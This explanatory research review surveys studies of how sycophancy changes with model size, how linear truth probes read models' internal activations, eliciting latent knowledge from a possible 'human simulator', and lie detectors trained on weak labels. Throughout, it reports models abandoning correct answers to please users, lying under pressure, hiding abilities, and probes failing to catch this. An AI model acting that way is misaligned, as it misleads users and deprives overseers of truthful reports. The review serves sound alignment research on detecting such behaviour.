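|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 3.5 | 2.59 | 0.34 |
| 4 billion parameters | 3.5 | 6.42 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion parameters | 3 | 13.09 | 0.57 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.5 | 13.72 | 1.06 |
| 14 billion parameters | 2.5 | 19.34 | 0.23 |

Liu and colleagues found that resistance grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The best support comes from comparing models of the same generation, where doubling the size added 3.8 points of resistance in generation 3.5 and 5.6 points in generation 2.5. But the two 4-billion-parameter models, which come from different generations, differ by 6.7 points, so changing the generation mattered more than doubling the size.

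The signal's location did not change steadily with size, and Liu and colleagues concluded that it depended mainly on the training recipe. The table gives mixed support for this. The two generation 3.5 models have almost identical ratios, but those of the two generation 2.5 models differ more than fourfold.

Resistance to a false claim also did not predict whether a model would defend its own answer. In a separate test with 30 factual questions, the user challenged the model's correct answer and suggested a wrong one. The 2-billion-parameter model gave in on 36.7% of the questions. The 4-billion-parameter generation 3 model gave in on 60%, although its resistance to false claims was about five times as high. With only 30 questions, the difference could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the larger model was better at defending its answers.

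One reason may be that a model uses the same neurons to correct the user and to doubt itself. With 20 neurons switched off, the 2-billion-parameter model no longer gave in on any of the 30 questions. But switching off just ten neurons cut the rate at which it corrected false claims from 51.5% to zero on 200 test prompts. A single internal change could therefore make a model less sycophantic on one test and more sycophantic on the other.

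Some of these changes were abrupt. On 16 prompts, the model initially corrected 14 false claims. It corrected 13 with one neuron switched off, nine with two off, and four with five off. Switching off more, up to ten, made no further difference. Several answers depended on the same few neurons and changed together, as a reporter's answers might if they all relied on one model of human reasoning. But the experiment switched off neurons in a finished model, and larger models may not necessarily lose or gain them in this way.

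### Broader definitions of sycophancy

Sycophancy fell steeply with size in a study of models that process images. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *SycoPhantasy*, asked six models with 450 million to 8 billion parameters to score how well 173,810 computer-generated portraits matched written descriptions. They counted a judgment as sycophantic if the score was at least 70 out of 100 but the model's explanation supported less than 30% of the description, with distinctive details counting for more. The rate of sycophantic judgments fell from 22.3% for the smallest model to 6.0% for one of the two with 7 billion parameters, and the correlation between the rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.96.

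This result depends heavily on the smallest model. The other five have between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the correlation among them is about −0.71, which is too weak to rule out chance with five models. Each model also came from a different developer. The two 7-billion-parameter models had rates of 10.5% and 6.0%, a difference that the number of parameters cannot explain.

The models also had no user to agree with. Shah and colleagues measured praise that the model did not justify, which could come from a tendency to please, from carelessness or from an inability to write a detailed explanation. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about whether larger models are less likely to substitute a person's belief for their own.

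In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) measured how much a model's judgment changed when users framed the same situation differently. They tested nine open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on requests for advice, personal disputes and statements containing unsupported assumptions. Each item had eight versions, including some in which the user sounded confident or distressed or asked for reassurance, and one in which the user asked for an independent judgment.

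Huang and colleagues' sensitivity score is the share of the 28 pairs of versions in which one answer is sycophantic and the other is not. If only one of the eight versions changes the model's judgment, seven pairs differ and the score is 0.25. The 70-billion-parameter model had the lowest average score, but scores varied widely among models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters and did not fall steadily with size. Huang and colleagues called this analysis exploratory, and only one of their models had more than 14 billion parameters.

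Asking for reassurance increased agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points, and asking for independent judgment reduced it by 20. A developer who changed the wording between models could easily mistake the resulting difference in agreement for an effect of scale. The sensitivity score also would not detect a model that agreed with the user every time, because the model's judgment would never change.

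### When weak models seem resistant

A model may avoid a sycophantic answer because it cannot produce one. Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, proposed this explanation after testing OpenAI models on arithmetic word problems. Each problem came with a note in which the user claimed to have calculated the answer but gave a wrong number. On the 100 problems with the longest solutions, GPT-3.5 never gave the user's number, while GPT-5.1 gave it eight times. GPT-3.5 solved only 43% of the problems, compared with 76% for GPT-5.1.

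Chang argued that a model has to construct plausible reasoning for the wrong number before it can agree with the user. On this account, GPT-3.5 could not do this on the hardest problems, so its score of zero was not a sign of honesty. On a broader set of 500 problems, which were easier on average, GPT-3.5 gave the user's number 68% of the time with a plain prompt, compared with 44% for GPT-4o.

The gap between zero and eight out of 100 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison between hard and easy problems is weaker. The prompt for the hard problems included an instruction for GPT-3.5 to put its own verified result ahead of the user's hint. The prompt behind the 68% figure did not, so the wording could explain much of the difference.

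A fairer comparison comes from runs in which a second model checked GPT-3.5's answers and sent bad ones back. GPT-3.5 followed none of the hints on hard problems and between 24% and 32% of those on easier ones. This evidence is still uncertain, because another row of the same results lists its rate as zero on the easier problems with the same checking method.

Chang's account of the eight failures also fits poorly with the proposed explanation. In each case, GPT-5.1 worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hint as its final answer. It did not construct a justification for the wrong number, so it is unclear why a weaker model could not do the same. A program extracted the final answers, and a similar pattern would appear if it sometimes picked up the number the model had just rejected.

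*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) cites what appears to be the same experiment as supporting evidence, so the two papers provide only one result on this question.

The general idea of a capability threshold is still plausible, and it would affect how developers interpret tests on small models. Suppose a small model is able to follow a wrong hint on only 5% of questions, and does so on 8% of those. Its overall rate is 0.4%, and a test with 100 questions has about a two-thirds chance of finding no cases. If a larger model is able to follow the hint on every question and also does so 8% of the time, its overall rate is 8%. Sycophancy would seem to have appeared with scale, although both models are equally likely to follow a wrong hint when they are able to.

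Researchers can look for a hidden tendency in a weak model by giving it whatever it lacks. Blank and colleagues in effect did this by naming a wrong option, which raised the smallest Qwen model's rate of giving in from 0.6% to 59.1%. This is more direct evidence than the arithmetic experiment because the model and the questions stayed the same. It supports the idea that a model can score low and still have the tendency, but not Chang's particular claim that models need to construct a justification.

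Researchers also need to know whether a model could have given the right answer. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, checked this for four reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted every question ten times without pressure, and Duszenko kept only the questions it got right more than half the time. When the prompt did include pressure, agreement with the user built up gradually as the model reasoned, instead of being fixed by the prompt. Because this buildup happened within single responses, it doesn't show whether the tendency changes gradually with model size.

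### Comparing beliefs with statements

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar check to dishonesty in general. It asks a model a factual question in several neutral ways to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, for example by having it answer questions about a fraudulent festival as a member of the organisers' publicity team. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model gave in the neutral setting. It scores accuracy separately by comparing the model's beliefs with the facts.

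Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation were more accurate but no more honest, and if anything were less honest. A single score for correct answers would have combined the two trends. The result gives reason to doubt that larger models will report more truthfully because they know more.

The capability threshold may contribute to the result. MASK counts an answer as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief, and weak models have fewer consistent beliefs. Measured honesty could therefore fall as training computation increases, even if models of every size were equally likely to contradict the beliefs they had. The fairest comparison would include only questions on which every model had a consistent belief, although these would tend to be easy.

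The rate of lying also varied widely between developers. In the original tests, xAI's Grok 2 lied in about 63% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest most often, in about 47%. Evasive answers counted as neither lies nor honest answers. In November 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 lied in 49% of cases when it reasoned before answering, up from 43% for the earlier Grok 4.

MASK covers many reasons a model might say something false, and pleasing the user is only one of them. A model that plays a dishonest publicist is following instructions, whereas a human simulator would give false answers to a person who sincerely asked for the truth. MASK is evidence that models can gain knowledge as they grow without reporting it more honestly. It is weaker evidence about which reporter a model would learn.

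### Scale or training recipe?

Model size and training method usually change together, so most of these studies cannot separate their effects. Even models from the same family can differ in training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters largely by having them imitate bigger ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through a longer training process of its own. The 14-billion-parameter model gave in to a plain objection 5.3% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The difference could come from size, training or both.

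When Blank and colleagues held size constant, the training recipe had a large effect. Versions of OLMo-3-7B that differed only in their teachers gave in to users 0.2% to 38.1% of the time. The Qwen3 models varied by only 13 percentage points, although the largest had more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. The range in the teacher experiment exaggerates how much ordinary recipes differ, because the experiment included deliberately reversed preferences, which no developer would normally use.

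A model's sycophancy can also depend on the size of the models that write its training data. OLMo-3-7B was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. OLMo-3-7B gave in to users 28.0% of the time when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers, 36.5% when a 14-billion-parameter model did, and 38.1% when a 32-billion-parameter model did. The sycophancy of the models that wrote the preferred answers does not fully explain this trend, because the 14-billion-parameter model was slightly less sycophantic than the 4-billion-parameter one.

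Sycophancy does not consistently rise or fall across successive generations of commercial models either. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang asked models whether the reasoning in 304 short cases was valid, then said their answers might be wrong and told them to think again. GPT-3.5 abandoned 20.7% of its correct answers, GPT-4-Turbo 37.9% and GPT-5.2 12.7%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet both abandoned about 75%. In this comparison, the developer seems to have mattered more than the model's capability.

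In the same paper, most of the models were almost unaffected when a user defended the flawed reasoning and said that colleagues agreed. So a model could resist a user's stated opinion and still abandon a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, even though researchers call giving in to either one sycophancy.

The early Anthropic and PaLM results are still the best evidence that size affects sycophancy, because each set covers a wide range of model sizes from a single developer. The OpenAI base models show that this effect does not appear with every training recipe. To separate the effects of size and recipe, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data, then repeat the series with a second recipe. If sycophancy rose with size in one series and fell in the other, developers who changed their recipe could not use trends from earlier models to predict how sycophantic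 the next one would be.

### From stated views to inferred ones

A human simulator might report what a person believes even when that person expresses no opinion and asks for the truth. A model that never defers to users' stated views could therefore still be a human simulator, since it might have learned to give the answer a typical labeller would accept. Training a model to ignore users' stated views would not necessarily prevent this.

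Two experiments by Perez and colleagues came closer to testing inference. In one, which used political questions, the biography revealed the user's general outlook but not their answer to the question, so the model had to make a small inference. In the other, models were more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user seemed less educated. This result resembles human simulation more than ordinary agreement does, because the user had not stated the misconception. But the model could have associated simple biographies with less accurate text, without inferring what the user believed.

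If a small model repeats a user's stated belief instead of giving the answer its own information supports, it already has the tendency required to simulate human beliefs. Simulator-like answers could then become common in larger models as they get better at predicting people, even if that tendency stays the same.

The speed of a shift from truthful reporting to simulating human beliefs would depend on whether the model lacked the ability to predict people or the tendency to answer as they would. If the tendency was already strong, simulated answers would become more common about as fast as the model learned to predict people. A change in the training recipe could make these answers common from one model to the next, even at the same size, if the model could already predict people well.

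## What probes of internal activations show across model sizes

Probes may help to reveal a human simulator even when its answers look truthful, because they read the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. If the predictor still represents the truth after its reporter has begun to simulate people, a probe might detect what the reporter leaves out.

### How to train and test a truth probe

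Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They ran 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, through a model and recorded the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this gives 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the statements and kept the rest for testing.

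The formula for this kind of linear probe is

p = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average of those lists over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one per activation. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w until p is high for true statements and low for false ones. Researchers call the resulting w a truth direction, because p rises as activations move along it.

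Researchers then test the probe by keeping w fixed and applying it to statements about another topic or with another structure. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher p than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

A probe with thousands of weights might find a pattern unrelated to what the model learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random parameters. Probes trained on the randomized model scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the original.

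An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, needs almost no labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The model reads each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and the probe gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋. Training minimises

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

averaged over the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Researchers then need a few labels to tell which end of the direction means "true".

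The method was attractive because labellers' mistakes could not affect a probe that hardly used their labels. But people's beliefs about a statement and its negation are also consistent. Someone who thinks the diamond is in the vault also thinks it is false that the diamond is missing, so a direction that encodes human belief could satisfy the consistency formula just as well as one that encodes truth.

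### Truth directions in larger models

Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a line once they are large enough. Probes trained on one topic also worked on other topics and sentence structures.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on eight Llama models, using plain statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They then tested the probes on negated statements about the same facts. The table shows the number of topics on which the probes did better than chance.

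| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues concluded that only the more capable models have a consistent truth direction. Small improvements on several topics could have produced the seemingly abrupt jump from zero passes to four between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, because a probe passed with any AUROC above 0.5. Capability also depends on more than size, since the newer 8-billion-parameter model did as well as the older 13-billion-parameter one.

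The choice of layer may have affected the counts too. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Poulis and colleagues found that early-layer probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. These probes had learned a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 12, that direction was about as strong as a more general truth direction, which dominated by the middle layers. Bao and colleagues probed the same model at around layer 12, so they might have counted more passes if they had probed a few layers later.

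The results from smaller models look more gradual. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The paper defines the truth direction as the main direction along which the paired activations differ, and compares it with a full probe whose weights are fitted to labelled statements. These are the AUROC scores for some of the models on 250 pairs.

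| Model | Single direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion, base | 0.777 | 0.875 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion, tuned | 0.876 | 0.883 |

Scores rose with size within the Qwen and Llama families. But instruction tuning raised Gemma's single-direction score by 0.099 without changing the model's size, slightly more than Qwen gained by going from 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. Gemma's full-probe score barely changed. Tuning seems to have concentrated existing information along a single direction, and a developer who tracked only the single-direction score could have mistaken this for a large gain in knowledge.

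Another of Vicidomini's findings is a reason for caution about trends based on a few models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. In the layers just after truth is easiest to read, attention tends to preserve the truth direction and the feed-forward part tends to weaken it. This opposition seemed to depend on scale across four models, but it did not follow parameter count once Vicidomini had measured ten. The sample of sentence pairs was too small to confirm or rule out an effect of scale. With only four models, a measurement unrelated to size will still rise or fall consistently with size about one time in 12.

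Probes also do much worse when a statement's truth takes several steps to work out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two or three. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

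The tests covered only models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) also found, in tests on 16 models, that common probing methods gave no reliable, transferable truth direction. These findings matter for the SmartVault because detecting an unfamiliar kind of tampering would probably take several steps of reasoning, unlike recalling which country Paris is in.

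### How a truth direction forms during training

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a model small enough that they could watch a truth direction form. Each training sequence consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In 99% of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A wrong first attribute is therefore a sign that the second will be wrong too, so the network can reduce its loss by predicting the second less confidently when the first is wrong.

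With a large number of possible attributes, the average reduction in loss is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, where ρ is the share of true sequences. This comes to one bit if half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits at 99%.

The network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training data. At that stage it still predicted the correct second attribute after a wrong first one. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the network became less confident on false sequences. The direction took longer to form when false sequences were rarer, and it never formed when there were none.

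In the trained network, the activations for a subject and its correct attribute roughly cancel out, so a true pair leaves a shorter vector than a false one. The network then rescales all vectors to a standard length, which magnifies whatever else the short ones contain. A linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones only after this rescaling.

Ravfogel and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B, a real language model, saved during training, and found a much slower change. A probe for whether the preceding sentences were true scored 0.467 after 1,000 training steps, 0.667 after 10,000, 0.802 after 60,000 and 0.831 at the end. Measured from a score of 0.5, the middle 80% of the rise took place between roughly 2,000 and 60,000 steps, a thirtyfold increase in training. The researchers suggest that the change was gradual because real text keeps introducing new facts.

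Even the abrupt change in the small network would not imply an abrupt change across model sizes. Suppose a truth direction forms suddenly at 7,500 batches in one network and at 6,500 in another twice as large. If developers train both for 100,000 batches, both finished networks have the direction, and nothing seems to change with size. If they stop at 7,000, only the larger network has it, so a modest difference in timing looks like a jump. Conversely, a direction could form slowly during training in every network able to represent it but never form in networks below some minimum size, making the change across sizes abrupt.

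### Models that make mistakes for Bob

A truth direction would be most useful if it were still present in a model that gives false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the original version of the experiment that uses the name "Bob" on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion each. They fine-tuned each model separately on 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

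The model was trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital, and he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Some prompts asked what Bob thinks, so the model was simulating a mistaken person.

The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured success as

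recovery = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

where A is the probe's AUROC when the correct answers count as true. The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the questions did not also get harder.

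Recovery increased with the model's capability, which is the most encouraging scaling result for probes. Across a roughly thirtyfold range of model sizes, Mallen and colleagues saw no sign that the truth became harder to find as models improved. A second technique, which flags prompts with unusual activations, scored about 0.95 without needing examples of false answers, and its performance varied little between models.

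Contrast-consistent search recovered 54%, but only 15% when it was trained on all the questions, including Bob's. That is disappointing because the method's main advantage is that it can use unlabelled questions. Usefully, though, it rarely tracked Bob's answers. Probes trained on labels sometimes tracked them in later layers, where activations are closer to the model's output, but did so much less in the middle layers.

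Quirky models are probably easier to probe than a human simulator would be, partly because their training rewarded correct answers for Alice, which encouraged keeping the truth available internally. Training that never distinguished the truth from a person's view might encourage this less. The fine-tuning was also light. Adjusting all the parameters instead of a small add-on lowered recovery by the best method from 76% to 69%, averaged over all the models except the largest. Longer training might make the truth even harder to recover.

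### Truth or what people believe?

Researchers usually train probes on facts such as the locations of cities, where the truth and informed opinion agree. A direction that encodes "people believe this" would therefore fit the labels as well as one that encodes "this is true". In Ravfogel and colleagues' small network, "truth" meant only the attribute that appeared most often with a subject in the training data. If most of that data had contained the same false belief, the network's truth direction would have marked it as true.

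Common misconceptions can help separate truth from human belief. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 30 ordinary science questions to find the small components of the feed-forward layers that were most active on correct answers. They then combined those components' votes to answer the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They also tested an older method that uses attention. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

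| Model | Answer the model finds most probable | Feed-forward signal | Attention signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 47.0 | 69.4 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43.8 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.9 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 38.7 | 70.4 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 39.3 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.0 | 68.1 | 58.6 |

The feed-forward signal beat the most probable answer by 21 to 36 points, so it was not just tracking which answer was likely to appear in text. It could still have tracked the wording of the options, which can give away the answers on this version. The components were selected on science questions, which makes this less likely. A signal for informed opinion would also score well here, and so would a human simulator.

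The effect of size depended on both the method and the model family, so developers using just one method would have seen the signal improve in one family and barely improve in the other. Between the two Llama 2 models, the feed-forward signal improved by 0.3 points and the attention signal by 6.6. Between the two Llama 3 models, the feed-forward signal improved by 7.3 points and the attention signal by 0.6.

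In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical characters and probed them on two kinds of false statement. Well-informed people of the time accepted the first kind, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" carries light. The second kind would have seemed false even then. The researchers set the probe's scale so that an average false statement scored 0 and an average true one scored 1.

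Fine-tuning models to play these characters raised the probe's score for once-accepted falsehoods by only 0.05 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.04 in the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The models confidently said things that the probe still scored as mostly false, which suggests that the probe was not simply tracking what the speaker said.

But these falsehoods ended up at 0.43 in Llama and 0.36 in Qwen. They had moved so little that they must have started at about 0.38 and 0.32, well above ordinary falsehoods. Topic and wording may explain some of this gap, but a probe that partly tracked how believable a claim is would also produce it. Role-play also lowered the scores of falsehoods the character would have rejected more than the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed, so the character's beliefs had some influence on the probe.

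Other kinds of training changed the scores more. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful. After this fine-tuning, scores for false statements that excused or denied historical evils rose by 0.28 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen. So training can change which statements a probe scores as true, as well as what the model says.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues separated truth from belief more directly. They gave models a character with a private false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and told them that the character might or might not express it. A probe that marks the false answer as true is tracking the character's belief. Two further tests separate truth from likelihood and from obedience to instructions. In the obedience test, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule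 and the wrong one follows it.

Eight earlier linear probes, which differed mainly in their training data, each failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then trained a new linear probe on simple facts and on examples in which the truth conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three. This is good evidence that a probe with better training data can separate truth from a character's belief. The models tested had 27 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the earlier probes' failures are not limited to small models.

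However, von Klinski and colleagues defined lying as contradicting what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, and they kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. A human simulator would state the human belief as a helpful assistant too, so its false answers about undetectable tampering would not count as lies under this definition.

According to *Not One Belief* (2026), a probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B's first answer tracks whichever answer the model keeps after the user replies. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes may capture a model's belief instead of the facts. A probe for a model's belief would be ideal for finding latent knowledge, unless that belief is just the answer the model has settled on giving.

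### Does a base model have beliefs of its own?

Some researchers doubt that a base model has beliefs of its own that a probe could find. Its training text comes from people with conflicting beliefs, such as astronomers and astrologers. To predict the next word, it has to infer what sort of person is writing and what that person would say. On this view, the model contains only simulated speakers, and the truth direction represents what a reliable speaker would assert.

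Ravfogel and colleagues' results offer some support. They found that false statements in a collection of news articles appear together about twice as often as chance would predict, so tracking whether a text is reliable helps a model. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after false sentences than after true ones. Pushing the activations along the truth direction made the correct answer more likely again. This direction therefore seems to encode, at least partly, the reliability of the surrounding text.

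The reply is that a model can simulate many different mistaken speakers more efficiently if it represents the facts once and each speaker's errors separately. The quirky models fit this account. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on correct answers, and the probes detected the truth almost as well when the model was simulating Bob (0.862) as they did in Alice's prompts (0.867). The historical role-play results also fit, because most of the truth representation stayed the same when the characters changed.

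Work on arithmetic also suggests that probes find more than popular opinion. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained only on one-step sums separated true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of the sums used random numbers, so popularity probably does not explain why the same direction worked for both. But a careful person would get these sums right too, so the result does not show whether the probe detects truth or what humans believe.

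None of these experiments includes a fact that every speaker in the training text gets wrong, which is the case that matters most for a human simulator. Representing such a fact may do little to help a model predict text. It would help the SmartVault's predictor more, because that model forecasts what a camera will record, and a hidden theft can affect later footage whether or not anyone believes it happened.

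### Using probes on the next model

Developers cannot simply copy a probe from one model to another, because its weights fit only the activations of the model it was trained on. Even the number of activations per layer changes, from 3,072 to 4,096 between the 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Llama models that Poulis and colleagues tested. Further training can also move the truth direction within a single model. After fine-tuning made Llama 3.3 70B harmful, its truth direction was about 55 degrees away from the old one.

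Researchers would have to train a new probe for each model. This brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because a probe is itself a simple reporter, and truth and human belief agree on most of its training questions. Simplicity cannot favour the truth, because a direction for truth needs as many weights as one for human belief. Which one the probe learns depends largely on which signal is stronger in the activations.

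Suppose a model's activations contain a truth signal of strength a and a human-belief signal of strength b at right angles to it. One common kind of probe subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. If people are right about every statement in the probe's training set, the probe weights each signal by its strength. A true statement that people believe then scores a² + b², and a true statement that people reject scores a² − b². Where truth and human belief differ, the probe therefore tracks truth if a is larger than b, and human belief if b is larger.

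The table shows illustrative AUROC values for a = 2 if every direction also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Strength of the belief signal (b) | Questions people get right | Questions people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Over 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 1.8 | Over 0.999 | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | Over 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | Over 0.999 | 0.34 |
| 3.0 | Over 0.999 | 0.02 |

The probe shifts from tracking the truth to tracking human belief while its score on ordinary questions stays nearly perfect. On questions that people get wrong, its score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as b rises from about 1.35 to 2.65. If b grew slowly with model size, developers would see intermediate scores, but only on these questions, and they would need to know the true answers.

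Adding correctly labeled misconceptions to the probe's training data would help. If they made up 10% of the statements, the probe would follow the truth until b reached about 2.24 instead of 2. If they made up half, its output would not depend on human belief at all, at least for beliefs that the model represents in the same way as these misconceptions. Larger models tend to predict people's answers better, which may mean that b grows with size, but the truth signal often gets stronger too. No published study compares the two across model sizes.

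If the truth signal stayed ahead, a shift in the reporter would show up as a growing gap between the probe's answers and the reporter's. Developers would still need to rule out other causes of the gap. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a suitable check, which is to compare the probes' results with those from the original model. Its probes often marked implanted false facts as true in multiple-choice questions, but they did much the same in the original model, which had never learned those facts, so the question format may have caused the result.

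Probing the wrong layer could also hide a real gap between what a model knows and what it reports. In four models that Vicidomini compared, the best layer for reading truth ranged from 32% to 54% of the way through the model, so a layer that works well in one model may work poorly in another. If developers probed too late in a larger model, the probe might follow the reporter's answers instead of the predictor's knowledge. The probe and the reporter would then agree even after the reporter had become a human simulator.

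## Experiments that train reporters on a weaker judge's labels

Experiments with weak judges test a reporter most directly, because the reporter can learn either to tell the truth or to predict what the judge will say. Researchers need to know the right answers themselves, so the judge is usually a small model, a person with limited time, or a simulation of such a person.

### Holding out one kind of question

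Christiano proposed an early version in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text. Developers who don't speak French then train the model to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check answers about grammar in a textbook and answers about word meanings in a dictionary, but they can't use either to look up whether the writer sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. The developers train it only on accurate answers about grammar and definitions, and bilingual people then mark its answers about tone.

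| What training rewards | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving plausible answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving accurate answers | Yes | Yes | No |

Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail without the middle row. A model asked whether a writer is angry or sad might reply that "en colère" means "angry". Someone who knows no French can see that this doesn't answer the question and penalise it. The model then has to either tell the truth about tone or bluff convincingly. Telling the truth may be easier to learn, because the model already answers truthfully about grammar and definitions. Even so, Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

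One objection is that rewarding plausible answers teaches a model to sound right. A model could also fall anywhere between complete honesty and pure bluff, for example by being coherent but wrong a tenth or a third of the time. The counterargument is that few ways of bluffing would pass every check people could devise, because passing them all would require understanding the subject very well. A failed experiment would count only against relying on honesty to generalise, and developers could still use AI to help people check difficult answers.

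Christiano wanted only three to five kinds of question, because the real problem involves a few large jumps. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On harder ones, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and nobody answers the hardest correctly. Christiano also worried that translation might be too easy a test, since the web contains many honest explanations of French sentences and few convincing bluffs. A model that plays StarCraft and answers questions about its games would be a better test if it had never read about StarCraft.

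Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with a similar design in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They got open models to lie in 12 settings, for example by flattering a user, hiding an ability or inventing a reason for an answer. They then trained Google's Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" using half of the kinds of lie, and tested them on the other half. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but the AUROC on the rest reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without training.

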